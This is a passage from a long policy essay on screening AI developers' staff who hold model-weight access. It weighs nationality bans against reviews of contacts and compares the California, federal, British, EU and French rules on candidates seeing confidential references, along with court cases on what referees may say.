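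Suppose the developer offers the job to a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident last year. An executive worried by the senators' letter then decides that no Chinese national may hold the keys to the weights, and withdraws the offer. That would very probably be illegal, because the developer needs no export licence to show her the weights and no other law or contract requires it to reject her. The executive's concern for national security does not create an exception. If she had declared a stake in a Chinese AI company and refused to discuss it, the developer could have rejected her for that, provided it would have treated anyone else the same way.

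### The case for closer scrutiny, and its costs

A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live in its territory, and even someone who has never wanted to steal anything may give in. China also rewards people who bring technology home, and Ding applied to one such programme. These are security reasons for looking harder at some foreign ties, and they do not assume that foreigners are less honest. It would be strange for a developer to ignore them when choosing the few people who can copy its weights.

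But the argument supports asking about particular ties, and a ban on a whole nationality would exclude many honest researchers for each thief it stopped. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them Chinese nationals, and that one in 200 of the Chinese nationals would steal its model weights, five times the rate of one in 1,000 among the others. Nobody knows the real rates. On average there would then be 1 thief among the Chinese nationals and 0.8 among everyone else. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove 199 honest researchers along with the 1 thief, and would not prevent almost half of the expected theft.

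If a review of contacts caught half of the thieves and wrongly flagged one honest person in twenty, it would flag about 0.9 thieves and 50 honest researchers. It would stop slightly fewer thieves than the ban, even if every follow-up investigation succeeded, but the developer would question the 50 honest people instead of excluding 199. A lawful ban would also stop fewer thieves than this calculation suggests, because it could not cover Chinese nationals whom the law protects as permanent residents. If half of the 200 were protected, and they were as likely to be thieves as the rest, the ban would stop an average of 0.5 thieves.

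Losing researchers could itself harm security. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. An export rule would reach fewer people, since that figure includes citizens and permanent residents. But the field clearly depends on Chinese universities. In a count by the research group MacroPolo, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China actively recruits these researchers, and one whom an American developer turns away could legally take her knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

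Suspicion can also make honest employees less useful to the security team. Suppose someone from a foreign ministry visits an engineer's parents and asks about her work. She is the person best able to warn her employer, but if she expects to lose her access or her job, she has a strong reason to keep quiet. Her employer should promise not to penalize her for reporting foreign pressure. It could temporarily move her to work that doesn't require access to the model weights, at the same pay, and help her contact the FBI.

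Foreign intelligence services can also use a nationality rule to work out whom to recruit instead. An American citizen with debts or a grievance would pass without being questioned, as would a North Korean posing as an American.

### Would a nationality rule have covered Alfozan?

If the Commerce Department had sent OpenAI an order with the same terms as Anthropic's, it would not have affected Abdulrahman Alfozan's access. The US Department of Justice called him a "Saudi national" when it announced his arrest, but prosecutors told the court that he had become a permanent resident in September 2020 and later applied for citizenship, CBS News reported. He was therefore not a foreign person under the export rules when OpenAI hired him in July 2025.

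A ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered him either. A ban on Saudi nationals would have covered him, but OpenAI would probably have broken the law if it had rejected a permanent resident on that basis. If his application for citizenship had succeeded first, even a rule that admitted only American citizens would have let him through. Besides, the charge against him is about recording conversations, whereas the June order restricted the use of models.

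A review of his contacts would have covered his role at the Saudi investment firm and, if he had answered truthfully, his alleged messages with a Saudi royal. His answers might have justified closer monitoring, but they would not have shown that he was going to record anyone. The review might therefore have flagged him for ties that may have been unrelated to the recordings.

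## What a candidate may see in California, Britain and the European Union

A review of contacts leaves a record of what other people said about the candidate. Whether she can read it depends on where she applies and who asked the questions. Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, as Just Security points out, and several also hire in Britain and the European Union.

Suppose a developer wants to hire a candidate for a job with access to model weights, and pays an outside agency to interview five of her former colleagues. Four praise her, but the fifth says she hid a second employer during her last year. In fact, she taught an evening course at a university with her manager's written permission, and the colleague saw a payslip and drew the wrong conclusion. The agency reports the claim, and the developer decides not to hire her. If she learns why, she can answer the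 claim the same day by forwarding her manager's email.

### An agency's report in California

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 in response to the growth of credit reporting, and California passed its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act in 1975, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (California)*. Both laws call a job candidate a "consumer", probably because of their origin in credit reporting.

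The federal law uses the term "investigative consumer report" for information about someone's character or reputation that an agency gathers in interviews. California's definition, in section 1786.2 of the California Civil Code, covers such information "obtained through any means", so it also applies to a firm that only reads a candidate's social media posts. An agency is anyone who collects this information for a fee to supply to others. A staffing firm that questions referees and sells the results to a developer might count as one. The California law also covers reports used to decide on promotion, reassignment or retention, so a developer has to follow it when paying an agency to rescreen existing staff.

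Before the interviews begin, the developer must give the candidate a written notice in a document that contains nothing else. Under section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code, the developer must use the notice to identify the agency, the purpose of the report and the nature and scope of the investigation, and to warn her that the report may cover her character and mode of living. She must then agree in writing. If she ticks the box on the form to ask for a copy, the developer must send her the report within three business days of receiving it, even if it hires her.

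According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the Act also bars an agency from reporting an adverse claim from an interview unless it has "followed reasonable procedures to obtain confirmation" from another source with independent and direct knowledge, or the person interviewed is the best possible source. The fifth colleague is hardly the best possible source on whether she had another employer, since he only saw a payslip. The agency should therefore look for somebody else who knows, such as her former manager or the university. Another colleague who had heard the story from him would not count, because that knowledge would be neither independent nor direct. The wording leaves a gap, because an agency that made a reasonable attempt and found nobody might argue that it had done enough.

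An agency generally may not report adverse information that is more than seven years old, so the colleague's story would be unusable if the payslip dated from 2017. The California Civil Code (2009) also bars an agency from repeating adverse information from an interview in a later report unless the agency verifies it again or received it within the previous three months. This partly addresses the problem of the manager whose doubts follow an engineer from one developer to the next, but only when an agency reports those doubts.

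The candidate can read the claim, but the agency does not have to tell her who made it. Section 1786.10 of the California Civil Code lets her inspect the agency's whole file on her and learn which employers received a report in the past three years. It exempts the names of people who spoke only for the purposes of the report. She may still guess who made the claim if, for example, the report mentions her payslip and only one of the five sat near enough to see it. The agency could reduce this risk by leaving out how he came to believe the claim, but the developer would then find the claim harder to judge.

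If she disputes the claim, the agency has 30 days to reinvestigate at no charge. It must consider what she sends, and delete or change anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. Her manager's email should settle the dispute. If it doesn't, she can add a statement, which the agency may limit to 500 words if it helps her write it. Any later report that repeats the claim must include the statement or a fair summary of it. She can also ask the agency to notify employers who received the claim during the previous two years.

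The dispute procedure protects the colleague's identity less clearly than the rest of the Act does. The agency must tell him about the dispute and pass on the relevant information the candidate has supplied. One provision repeats that the agency's letters to her need not name him, but another lets her ask for the name and telephone number of "any furnisher of information" the agency contacted while reinvestigating. A court might read "furnisher" to mean only a business that supplies records, in which case the agency would not have to give her his name.

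A developer that rejects her after obtaining such a report must tell her so and name the agency. Under the *2010 California Code* (2010), a developer that does not comply with the Act can owe her $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus her legal costs. Any waiver of these rights is void.

### When the developer makes the calls itself

If the developer's own recruiter telephones the same five people, almost none of this applies. The California Civil Code expressly leaves unchanged the existing law on reference checks that an employer makes without an agency. The main exception covers public records, such as those of arrests, convictions and lawsuits, so it does not apply to a colleague's remark about a payslip. Under section 1786.53, an employer that finds a public record of this kind itself must give the candidate a copy within seven days, unless she has waived that right.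 If the employer then decides against her, it must give her a copy even if she signed a waiver.

The difference is hard to justify as fair, because the recruiter's notes can lose her the job as easily as the agency's report can. The recruiter needs no second source and can consider a ten-year-old grudge. The practical argument for the rule is that requiring a written notice and a copy for every informal call would burden a shop that hires two people a year, but an AI developer with its own investigators can handle the paperwork.

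She might also use the California Consumer Privacy Act, which since January 2023 has let job applicants request the personal information that larger companies hold about them. Her request must not harm the rights and freedoms of other people, so the developer might refuse to release the colleague's remark, or release it in a form that does not identify him. It is unclear how much of the notes of a confidential call she could obtain this way.

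Labor Code section 1198.5 lets current and former employees inspect their personnel records. A recent amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 513* (2025), added education and training records from 1 January 2026, according to Stokes Wagner's *California Senate Bill 513*. But the section excludes letters of reference, records about a possible criminal offence, and reports the employer obtained before the person started work. Even if the developer had hired her despite the allegation, she could not use this right to read it, although the agency would have to keep its report available to her for two years.

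A Californian employee can more easily see complaints that colleagues make after she starts. She may inspect records relating to "any grievance" concerning her, with the names of colleagues who are not supervisors removed. She can therefore be better placed to answer a colleague at her current company than a colleague at her previous one.

### The federal notice before a refusal

The federal Act also applies in California, and is the main protection for candidates in states without a similar law. *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a developer that uses an agency to tell the candidate in writing that it may obtain a report, and to get her written permission. Before rejecting her even partly because of the report, the developer must send her a copy and a description of her rights.

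Sending the copy before the rejection gives a candidate the chance to correct the claim while the job is still open. However, the section sets no minimum period between the two and does not require the developer to wait for her answer. After the rejection, she has 60 days to request another copy free of charge, and she may dispute mistakes with the agency.

*Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*, another section of the U.S. Code, adds rules for reports based on interviews. The developer must tell the candidate about such a report within three days of ordering it, and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry if she asks in writing. The rule on confirming adverse interviews is the same as California's, and the agency may likewise withhold the names of people who spoke only for the report, unless a court orders otherwise during a lawsuit.

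The biggest practical difference is that federal law does not require the developer to send the report to candidates who get the job, whereas in California they need only tick a box to get it.

### Does the California Act prevent counterintelligence checks?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities counter economic espionage, thinks these rights make serious vetting impossible. *Stealth Stealing* (Lyons, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a more serious version of the suspicion about the candidate's evening course. In his example, a technology company hires someone and has no way to know that they draw a second salary from a programme affiliated with the Chinese military.

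He asked Congress to let companies, particularly in technology, check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override the California Act where it would prevent these checks. The Act requires disclosure, consent and, if the candidate asks, a copy of the report. He argued that it "in effect" prevents counterintelligence assessments, because candidates should not see them.

The text of the Act supports only part of this. It does not prohibit questions about foreign employers, money or contacts. It also does not cover assessments by a developer's own staff, so the insider-risk investigators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised for could assess a candidate without obtaining an agency's report. A developer could also pay an agency to gather facts and have its own analyst judge what they mean. The Act would then let the candidate demand the agency's report from the developer,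 but not the analyst's conclusions.

Lyons also omits the Act's exemption for suspected misconduct. An employer that orders a report because it suspects someone of wrongdoing does not have to give that person notice, obtain consent or send a copy. A developer that finds unexplained downloads by an employee can therefore have an agency question her colleagues without alerting her. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, cautions that certain duties still apply if the employer then acts against her, but by then the investigators have had time to preserve the evidence.

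His complaint is stronger when applied to routine screening. A developer that checks every applicant for foreign influence does not suspect any of them in particular, so it cannot rely on the exemption. A foreign intelligence service could send five applicants with different cover stories, have each tick the box for a copy, and compare the reports to learn which companies the agency had searched for, which former colleagues it had probably reached and which story had passed the check. The reports on successful applicants would be the most useful, because they would show what the agency had missed.

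Small developers are also in a harder position than OpenAI. A start-up with 40 employees may have nobody who knows how to trace a foreign company's ownership, and if it pays an outside firm to do so, that firm will probably count as an agency. Legal risk may discourage it further. If it left the tick-box off 200 forms and every candidate sued separately, it could owe at least $2 million. The California Supreme Court has also held that one report can fall under both this Act and the state's credit-reporting law, so an employer may have to comply with both (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). A rule can deter a cautious company from doing something lawful, and Lyons may have seen this happen to companies he advised, though he gives no example in his testimony.

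Overriding the California Act would not be enough to give him what he wants. The federal Act would still require the developer to get the candidate's permission, and to show her the report before rejecting her because of it. Congress would also have to add an exception to the federal Act, whose existing exception for national security covers only federal agencies. To use that exception, the head of the agency, or a senior official authorized by the head, must find in writing that giving her the report early would cause a specified harm, such as the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of a witness. Once the investigation is over or the reason for secrecy has gone, the agency must give her a copy without the classified parts.

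Congress has dealt with a similar complaint before. In 1999, Federal Trade Commission staff concluded that outsiders who regularly investigate employee misconduct for a fee are reporting agencies. A U.S. House committee examined that opinion at a hearing. Employers objected that they could hardly ask a suspect's permission to investigate, or hand over a report that named the witnesses. A coalition that included SHRM promoted an amendment, which took effect for workplace investigations on 31 March 2004. It lets an employer investigate suspected misconduct without the usual notices, but if the employer punishes the employee, it must give her a summary of the report's "nature and substance", as the law firm Littler explains. The summary can omit the witnesses' names.

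The same approach would address most of Lyons's concern about routine checks. For the few jobs with access to model weights, Congress could let a developer delay the copy and remove details of its methods, but still require it to tell a rejected candidate what the agency had alleged. Just Security proposes overriding the state's procedural rules only for defined sensitive AI roles and keeping the state's other protections. That is narrower than Lyons's proposal, but a candidate for one of those roles would still need a way to answer a false claim.

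### Errors that nobody can see

The best argument against secret assessments is that a candidate cannot correct a mistake she does not know about. California's legislature made a version of this argument in section 1786 of the state's Civil Code, where it found that identity theft can go unnoticed for years and that people are best protected if they "are automatically given copies" of reports about them.

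The legislature updated that section in 2002, long before the laptop farms described earlier, but its reasoning applies well to them. If a North Korean worker had used the candidate's name to get a remote job, her tax record could show a second employer she had never heard of. An agency that checked the colleague's story against such records would seem to have confirmed it. A developer that kept the report secret would reject the victim of the fraud as a suspected spy, and she would not know that someone was working in her name. If she saw the report, she could tell the developer, the tax authorities and the company that had hired the impostor.

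Showing candidates the claims also makes the remaining doubts more reliable. Of the 55 doubts in the earlier example of confidential references, 5 were right. Suppose 30 of the 50 honest candidates under suspicion could clear themselves with a document, and none of the dishonest ones could. The developer would then have 25 doubts, 5 of them right, which is one in five instead of one in eleven. A few dishonest candidates would probably forge a document or give a false explanation, so the developer should confirm what candidates send with the manager or university concerned.

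Lyons's own evidence gives a further reason to ask candidates. He says that researchers who join Chinese talent programmes often do not know that the sponsoring organisation works for the government, because the invitation looks like an ordinary professional opportunity. Such a candidate may have an honest explanation and be willing to cut the tie once she understands it. Lyons also proposes requiring organisations that receive support from certain foreign states to disclose it in a public register, along with any officer or key employee who belongs to a state talent programme. A developer could ask a candidate openly about an entry there, because it would have no informant to protect.

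### Britain's exemption for confidential references

In Britain, the candidate ordinarily has a broad right to see what the developer holds about her. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, including other people's opinions of them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The right covers the recruiter's notes as well as the agency's report, so it appears wider than California's.

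In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts confidential references from a candidate's right to see her personal data. Paragraph 24 of Schedule 2 applies to a reference given in confidence for someone's actual or prospective employment, education or training, voluntary work, appointment to an office, or provision of services, which can include work as a contractor. Where the exemption applies, the developer need not give the candidate a copy of the reference or tell her that it has one.

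The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, says in its guidance that the exemption applies to both the company that gives the reference and the company that receives it. In its example, an employer sends a confidential reference about an employee to another company. The employee can ask either company for the reference, and both can refuse. The previous law, from 1998, exempted only the organisation that gave the reference, so a candidate could ask the new employer for it. The new employer then had to consider whether it could release the reference without unfairly exposing the writer.

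Britain's exemption for confidential references applies whether or not disclosure would do any harm. An American agency that relies on the Privacy Act's exemption for clearance files must still release whatever would not identify a confidential source, but a British employer can withhold a whole reference, including a remark about punctuality that anyone in the office might have made. The employer may choose to release the reference, subject to its promise to the referee. Anthropic promises to tell applicants about worrying screening results only where the law requires it, and British law often does not require it for a confidential reference.

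It is less certain how far the exemption covers the five interviews. Each colleague's confidential account to the agency is probably a reference, even though nobody wrote a letter. The agency's own rating of the candidate as a high risk looks more like an assessment by someone who has never met her. If the exemption does not cover the rating, the developer must consider her request under the ordinary rules on information that identifies another person. It would ask whether the colleague consents and, if not, whether disclosure would still be reasonable given any duty of confidentiality it owes him. She might then receive the rating with the explanation blacked out, and learn that someone had accused her but not what the accusation was.

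The developer must also have promised referees confidentiality. If it never told them whether candidates could read their answers, it may struggle to show that they spoke in confidence. It would do better to decide this before the interviews and tell everyone concerned.

Under paragraph 24, the candidate still has the right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the developer must still keep data accurate. These protections are of little practical use to a candidate who cannot find out that the developer believes she had a second employer.

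The exemption is easier to defend for a routine reference that affects one job among many. A frank academic referee would write blander letters if every student could request a copy. The case is weaker for a specific accusation of concealment, because the colleague's account is either true or false and the candidate has the documents that could show which. A British developer can still ask every candidate a routine question about other paid work, like the question about copied files suggested earlier.

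### The right of access in the European Union

The EU's GDPR contains no general exemption for references. Article 15 gives the candidate a right to a copy of her personal data and, if she did not supply it, to any available information about its source. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted personal data broadly. In *Nowak v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland had asked to see his marked script from an exam he failed. The court held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they expressed an opinion about him. By the same reasoning, the colleague's claim about the job candidate is her personal data.

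The comments also reveal something about the person who makes them. Article 15(4) protects that person by providing that the right to a copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, though the regulation's preamble adds that this should not be a reason to withhold everything. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises organisations to establish first that disclosure would cause actual harm in the particular case, and then to try to reconcile the two people's rights, for example by removing a name.

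In the example, this is easier because the agency interviewed five people. The developer could write that one former colleague believed she had concealed a second employer in her last year. Any of the five might have said so, and she would have enough information to reply. The developer could leave out the payslip, which might identify the colleague. If the agency had interviewed only one person, removing his name would not hide his identity, and the developer would have a stronger argument for withholding more.

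The candidate need not receive the original document. In a 2023 case that began with a request to the Austrian business information agency CRIF, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must get a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data. They must get extracts from the document only when the data would be hard to understand or use without them. A summary that mentioned "concerns about transparency" would not faithfully reproduce a claim about a second job.

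Member states can restrict the right by national law, so the answer also differs within the EU. Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, restricts access to opinions given in confidence to someone with a legitimate interest in receiving them. The Irish regulator interprets this narrowly. Marking a page "confidential" is not enough, and managers cannot normally rely on the restriction, because giving opinions on staff is part of their job. The colleague in the example was not her manager, which helps the developer, but a statement that she had a second employer is closer to an allegation of fact than an opinion.

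Under articles L1221-8 and L1221-9 of the French Labour Code, an employer must tell candidates in advance which recruitment methods it will use, and may not collect personal information about them by a means it has not disclosed. A secret call to a candidate's former colleague therefore breaks the law in France, although the same call by a recruiter in California would ordinarily fall outside the California Act. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, has long accepted that employers may take references from a candidate's managers and colleagues as long as the candidate knows about it.

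French employers may also ask only for information that is directly and necessarily linked to the job or helps to assess the candidate's professional abilities. A question about undisclosed second jobs would probably be allowed for someone who will guard model weights, but a question about her politics or her parents' health would not. If a dishonest candidate is told about the check in advance, she could ask friends to stay silent about a second employer. But an agency can keep much of the benefit of a back-channel reference by choosing the interviewees itself and not telling her whom it will call.

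### When courts open confidential evaluations

Courts can order disclosure in a lawsuit even if a referee was promised secrecy. Both the Californian and the federal Act expressly allow this for an agency's sources. The leading judgments on evaluations that employers wanted to keep confidential come from discrimination cases.

In 1985, the University of Pennsylvania refused tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton School. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that the university had discriminated against her by race, sex and national origin. She said that the department chairman had sexually harassed her, and that he wrote a negative letter after she insisted on a professional relationship. The EEOC demanded her tenure file and those of five men whom she said the university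 had treated more favourably. The university withheld the confidential letters from evaluators and the records of its committees' discussions.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the university in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university had argued that academics would stop writing frank assessments, and asked that the EEOC at least show a special need for each file. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that any evidence of discrimination was likely to be in those files, and that Congress had not created a privilege for them. He accepted that some evaluators might become less candid, but thought that others would support their judgements with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. Ceci and Peters's experiment with student references supports the prediction that some evaluators would become less candid, but it did not test whether others would give more specific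 examples.

The ruling gave the files to the EEOC, which may not publish them while it investigates, but did not entitle every disappointed professor to read the letters about them. The candidate in the example could benefit if she alleged, say, that the developer had believed the story because of her Chinese surname and had ignored similar stories about other candidates. Investigators could then compare her report with the other candidates' reports.

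In Britain, a candidate who brings a claim can see confidential reports if the court or tribunal finds that disclosure is necessary to decide the case fairly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out this test in *Science Research Council v. Nassé* (1979). Joan Nassé, a clerical officer at the council, claimed that it had passed her over for a promotion interview because she was married and active in a trade union. She asked for the confidential reports on herself and on two colleagues whom the council had put forward. The Lords held that neither confidentiality nor relevance alone settles whether a document must be disclosed. If there is a dispute, the tribunal should read the documents itself. It can then cover up names and irrelevant passages, or look for the same information elsewhere.

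This procedure suits confidential references well. A judge could read the colleague's claim, see that the case depends on it and order the developer to disclose its substance. Disclosing his name might also be necessary if his motives were in dispute. The exemption in paragraph 24 would not prevent this, because it applies to data protection requests, not tribunal orders.

The EU's Court of Justice has given rejected candidates less help in obtaining evidence about rivals. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company, which rejected her without an interview or an explanation. In *Meister v. Speech Design* (2012), the court held that EU discrimination law did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information among the facts suggesting discrimination.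 An employer that refuses all information to protect a referee therefore risks having that refusal used as evidence against it.

All these routes depend on the candidate suspecting that she has grounds to sue. If she is rejected and never learns that the agency interviewed anyone, she probably won't bring a claim, and without a claim no judge will read the file. This is partly why notice before the interviews is valuable, even where she can't see the report.

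The table shows how the rules apply to the candidate if all five colleagues spoke in confidence. Several answers are inferences from the wording of the laws.

| Place and interviewer | Does she know about the interviews beforehand? | Can she read the claim about a second employer? | Can she learn who made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, outside agency | Yes, and she must consent | Yes, within three business days of the developer receiving the report, if she ticks the box | Only by guessing or through a lawsuit |
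| California, developer's own recruiter | Perhaps in general terms, from a privacy notice | Unclear; she can make a privacy request, but the developer may withhold the claim to protect the colleague | Probably only by guessing or through a lawsuit |
| US state with no similar law, outside agency | Yes, and she must consent | Yes, before the developer rejects her because of it | Only by guessing or through a lawsuit |
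| Britain, either | Not necessarily | Usually not | Only if the developer chooses to tell her or a tribunal orders it |
| France, either | Yes | Probably, at least in substance | Probably not, unless he agrees or a court orders it |
| Ireland, either | Usually, at least in general terms | Probably, unless the claim counts as a confidential opinion | Probably not, unless he agrees or a court orders it |

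## What a referee or former employer may say

A candidate who learns that she lost a job because of what a former manager said may be able to sue him or his company. If he praises her and hides something dangerous, a person she later harms may be able to sue. Three court cases from the 1990s in England and the United States help explain why many employers now say very little about former staff. Recruiters who want to know more turn to private phone calls.

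### Careless criticism

In July 1989 Guardian Assurance, a British insurer, bought the estate agency where Graham Spring worked as an office manager. The agency's new chief executive did not get on with him and dismissed him without explanation. Spring then applied to sell policies for another insurer, Scottish Amicable. Industry rules required Scottish Amicable to obtain references, and Guardian replied that, according to his former superior, Spring was "a man of little or no integrity" and could not be regarded as honest. It also accused him of a serious case of mis-selling. Scottish Amicable and two other companies that received the same reference turned him down.

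The trial judge found that Spring had been incompetent in the mis-selling case but not dishonest. His accusers believed what they said but had not investigated it thoroughly. But the Court of Appeal ruled against him in 1992. It held that a referee owed the subject no duty of care, so Spring could sue only for defamation or malicious falsehood, according to The Independent. Those claims would have failed because his accusers had acted without malice.

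In *Spring v Guardian Assurance Plc* (1994), the House of Lords reversed that decision by four votes to one. The majority held that an employer must take reasonable care when giving a reference, and can owe damages for a careless reference even if it was sincere. According to a summary of the ruling, most of the judges would also have treated this duty as an implied term of Spring's employment contract.

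Guardian had argued that such a duty would frighten referees into silence. Lord Lowry dismissed this as a "spectre" and thought the near-certain damage to the subject of a careless reference mattered more. In the experiments on student references, secrecy made advisers more critical. This suggests that he was too dismissive, but the experiments did not test the fear of a lawsuit.

### Accurate and fair

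A later case, *Cox v Sun Alliance Life Ltd* (2001) in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, makes the duty easier to understand. Michael Cox ran a branch of the insurer Sun Alliance, which suspended him over his management style after his staff rebelled against him in 1989. An agent who owed Sun Alliance a lot of money then claimed to have paid Cox and his wife £1,250, but changed his story about whether most of it was a cheque or cash. The company never interviewed the agent in person or put an accusation of dishonesty to Cox. A two-day search of Cox's office found no evidence of fraud. In March 1990 Cox resigned with £15,000 in compensation, pay in lieu of notice and an agreed reference, which was bland but favourable.

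That summer Cox's new employer asked Sun Alliance for a reference. Malcolm Jones, a personnel manager, wrote very little on the form and invited the company to telephone. He asked for strict confidence, then implied that Sun Alliance had suspended Cox over corrupt payments and had investigated them at length. Within three weeks Cox had to resign. The only payment Cox admitted was a £250 cheque to his wife, and he had an innocent explanation for it. A dying friend had asked for help selling his business, and Cox's wife had worked on its accounts. The court thought that if Jones had mentioned only the cheque, the new employer would probably have asked Cox about it.

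The court held that Jones had failed to take care to be accurate or fair. Sun Alliance should have limited its criticism to matters it had reasonably investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe were true. It did not have to finish its investigation after Cox left, or tell his new employer everything it knew.

The judges contrasted this with an earlier case about Hackney council in London. An employee named Bartholomew had left under a settlement while facing disciplinary proceedings. In its reference, the council wrote that it had suspended him on a charge of gross misconduct and that the proceedings had lapsed when he left. The council won, although nobody had proved the charge, because it had stated only a few indisputable facts.

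In the earlier example, the engineer's former manager heard from a colleague that she had copied a folder, and the company never looked into it. If he repeated the claim as fact in England and she lost the job, his company would probably be liable. If the company had begun an inquiry before she left, it could say so, as long as it made clear that the inquiry had reached no conclusion.

### Misleading praise

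A referee can also harm people by leaving out important information. A 13-year-old student in Livingston, California, alleged that her school's vice-principal had molested her. Education Week (1997) reported that three of his former employers had recommended him highly without mentioning earlier allegations of sexual misconduct. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, the California Supreme Court held that all three could be liable to the student for negligent misrepresentation and fraud, even though they had not written to her.

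The court limited this duty to misrepresentations that create "a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury". FindLaw's *Reference Letters* explains that an employer normally has no duty to disclose bad information about a former employee. It becomes liable by giving a misleading picture, so the three districts would have faced much less legal risk if they had only confirmed the man's dates of employment, though this would not have made the student any safer.

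The ruling therefore has limited use for an AI developer. If a former employer praised an engineer it knew to be a thief, and she then copied the developer's model weights, the loss would be financial and the developer would need some other legal ground to recover it. The ruling would be more relevant if the former employer had caught her trying to sell instructions for a biological weapon and still called her "completely trustworthy", because it could foresee that somebody might get hurt.

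### Retaliation after someone has left

Shell Oil fired Charles Robinson in 1991, and he complained to the EEOC that the company had dismissed him because of his race. While the complaint was pending, he applied for a job at another company, which asked Shell for a reference. Robinson claimed that Shell gave him a bad one to punish him for complaining.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids an employer to retaliate against "employees" who complain of discrimination, and a lower court had decided that Robinson was no longer an employee. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil Co.* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the word includes former employees. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the word was ambiguous, but that people who complain about a dismissal have by definition already lost their jobs. If the law did not protect them, he reasoned, employers could use the threat of a bad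 reference to discourage complaints, and would have a reason to fire people who seemed likely to complain.

The Court decided only that Robinson could sue, not whether Shell had retaliated, and he later lost his original discrimination claim. Title VII also protects only people who complain of discrimination or help others to do so. An engineer whose former employer gives her a bad reference because she criticised its safety testing would need to sue under a different law.

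### What California protects

Under the defence of qualified privilege, a referee who says something false and damaging is not liable for defamation if they said it without malice to someone with a proper interest in hearing it. Malice here means roughly ill will, or not caring whether the statement is true.

California's *Civil Code section 47(c)* applies this defence to employers. A current or former employer may describe an applicant's job performance or qualifications when asked by a company that it reasonably believes is considering hiring her. The employer must have credible evidence and act without malice. It may also say whether it would rehire her.

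*Job References in California*, a guide by the law firm Work Lawyers, warns that a former employee can claim triple damages if a company gives a potential employer false information about them, or volunteers information to stop them from getting a job. A security chief who phones five other developers to warn them about an engineer therefore takes a bigger risk than one who waits to be asked.

The privilege also excludes statements about an applicant's speech or activities that the constitution or another law protects (*2014 California Code*, 2014). Nolo's guide for the public, *California Reference Check Laws*, describes the same exception. A manager who tells a recruiter "She reported us to the attorney general" is therefore taking a risk, even if the statement is true and made without ill will.

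The table applies these rules to five things the engineer's former manager might tell another developer who asks about her. The assessments are inferences, and a court with more facts might decide differently.

| What he says | Legal risk in England | Legal risk in California | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| She worked here from 2021 to 2025 | Very low | Very low | Nothing about her conduct |
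| She is completely honest (he believes she is a thief) | Mainly from the developer, if it relied on him | Mainly if he could foresee physical injury | Something he thinks is false |
| We would not rehire her | Low, unless it gives an unfair impression | Low, if he is honest | That something may be wrong, but not what |
| She stole a folder of our code | High, because nobody investigated | Substantial, because a rumour may not be credible evidence | An allegation with no support |
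| Our logs show that she copied a folder on 3 May, and we never asked her why | Low, if true | Low, if true | A fact that she can explain |

The last answer is the most useful to the developer and the fairest to the engineer, but the referee can give it only if somebody has checked the logs.

### Why many employers confirm only dates

Many employers in California limit themselves to a worker's dates, job title and eligibility for rehire, according to the law firm Work Lawyers. This is the firm's observation, not a survey result, but employers have an obvious reason to say so little. If one frank criticism in 500 led to a lawsuit that cost $200,000 to defend, each such criticism would cost the former employer $400 on average, and only the next employer would benefit from the warning. A defence such as qualified privilege helps a company win a lawsuit but does not make up for all the time its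 managers spend on it.

Every AI developer would benefit if the others gave franker references, but each is safest saying nothing itself. When employers say nothing, an engineer who resigned after being caught sending 3,000 internal files to a private account would get the same reference as one who left on excellent terms. Settlements can also hide misconduct, because a company that wants a quiet departure may agree to give a good reference, as Sun Alliance did.

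Recruiters often try to get around this silence by asking whether the former employer would rehire the candidate, but the answer is hard to interpret. A company may refuse to rehire anyone who left for a competitor or accepted a severance payment. A recruiter who hears "no" should ask whether such a policy exists before concluding anything about the candidate.

Some employers ask candidates to sign a release, a promise not to sue over what a referee says. A release may make a former employer more willing to talk, but its value is uncertain. Seyfarth cites two decisions from 1999. In one, a release barred a worker's defamation claims against a former employer. In the other, a court held that under California law a release could not excuse intentional defamation committed after it was signed.

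A regulator could instead require employers to answer. When Cox left Sun Alliance, insurers had to reply to a reference request about a sales representative within 15 working days, with "full and frank disclosure" of relevant matters they believed, or had reasonable grounds to believe, to be true. A similar rule for people with access to model weights would end the advantage of staying silent, but it would not ensure accuracy. Jones made his calls under that rule, and the House of Lords had to add the duty of care to protect people like Spring.

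### Calls outside the official channel

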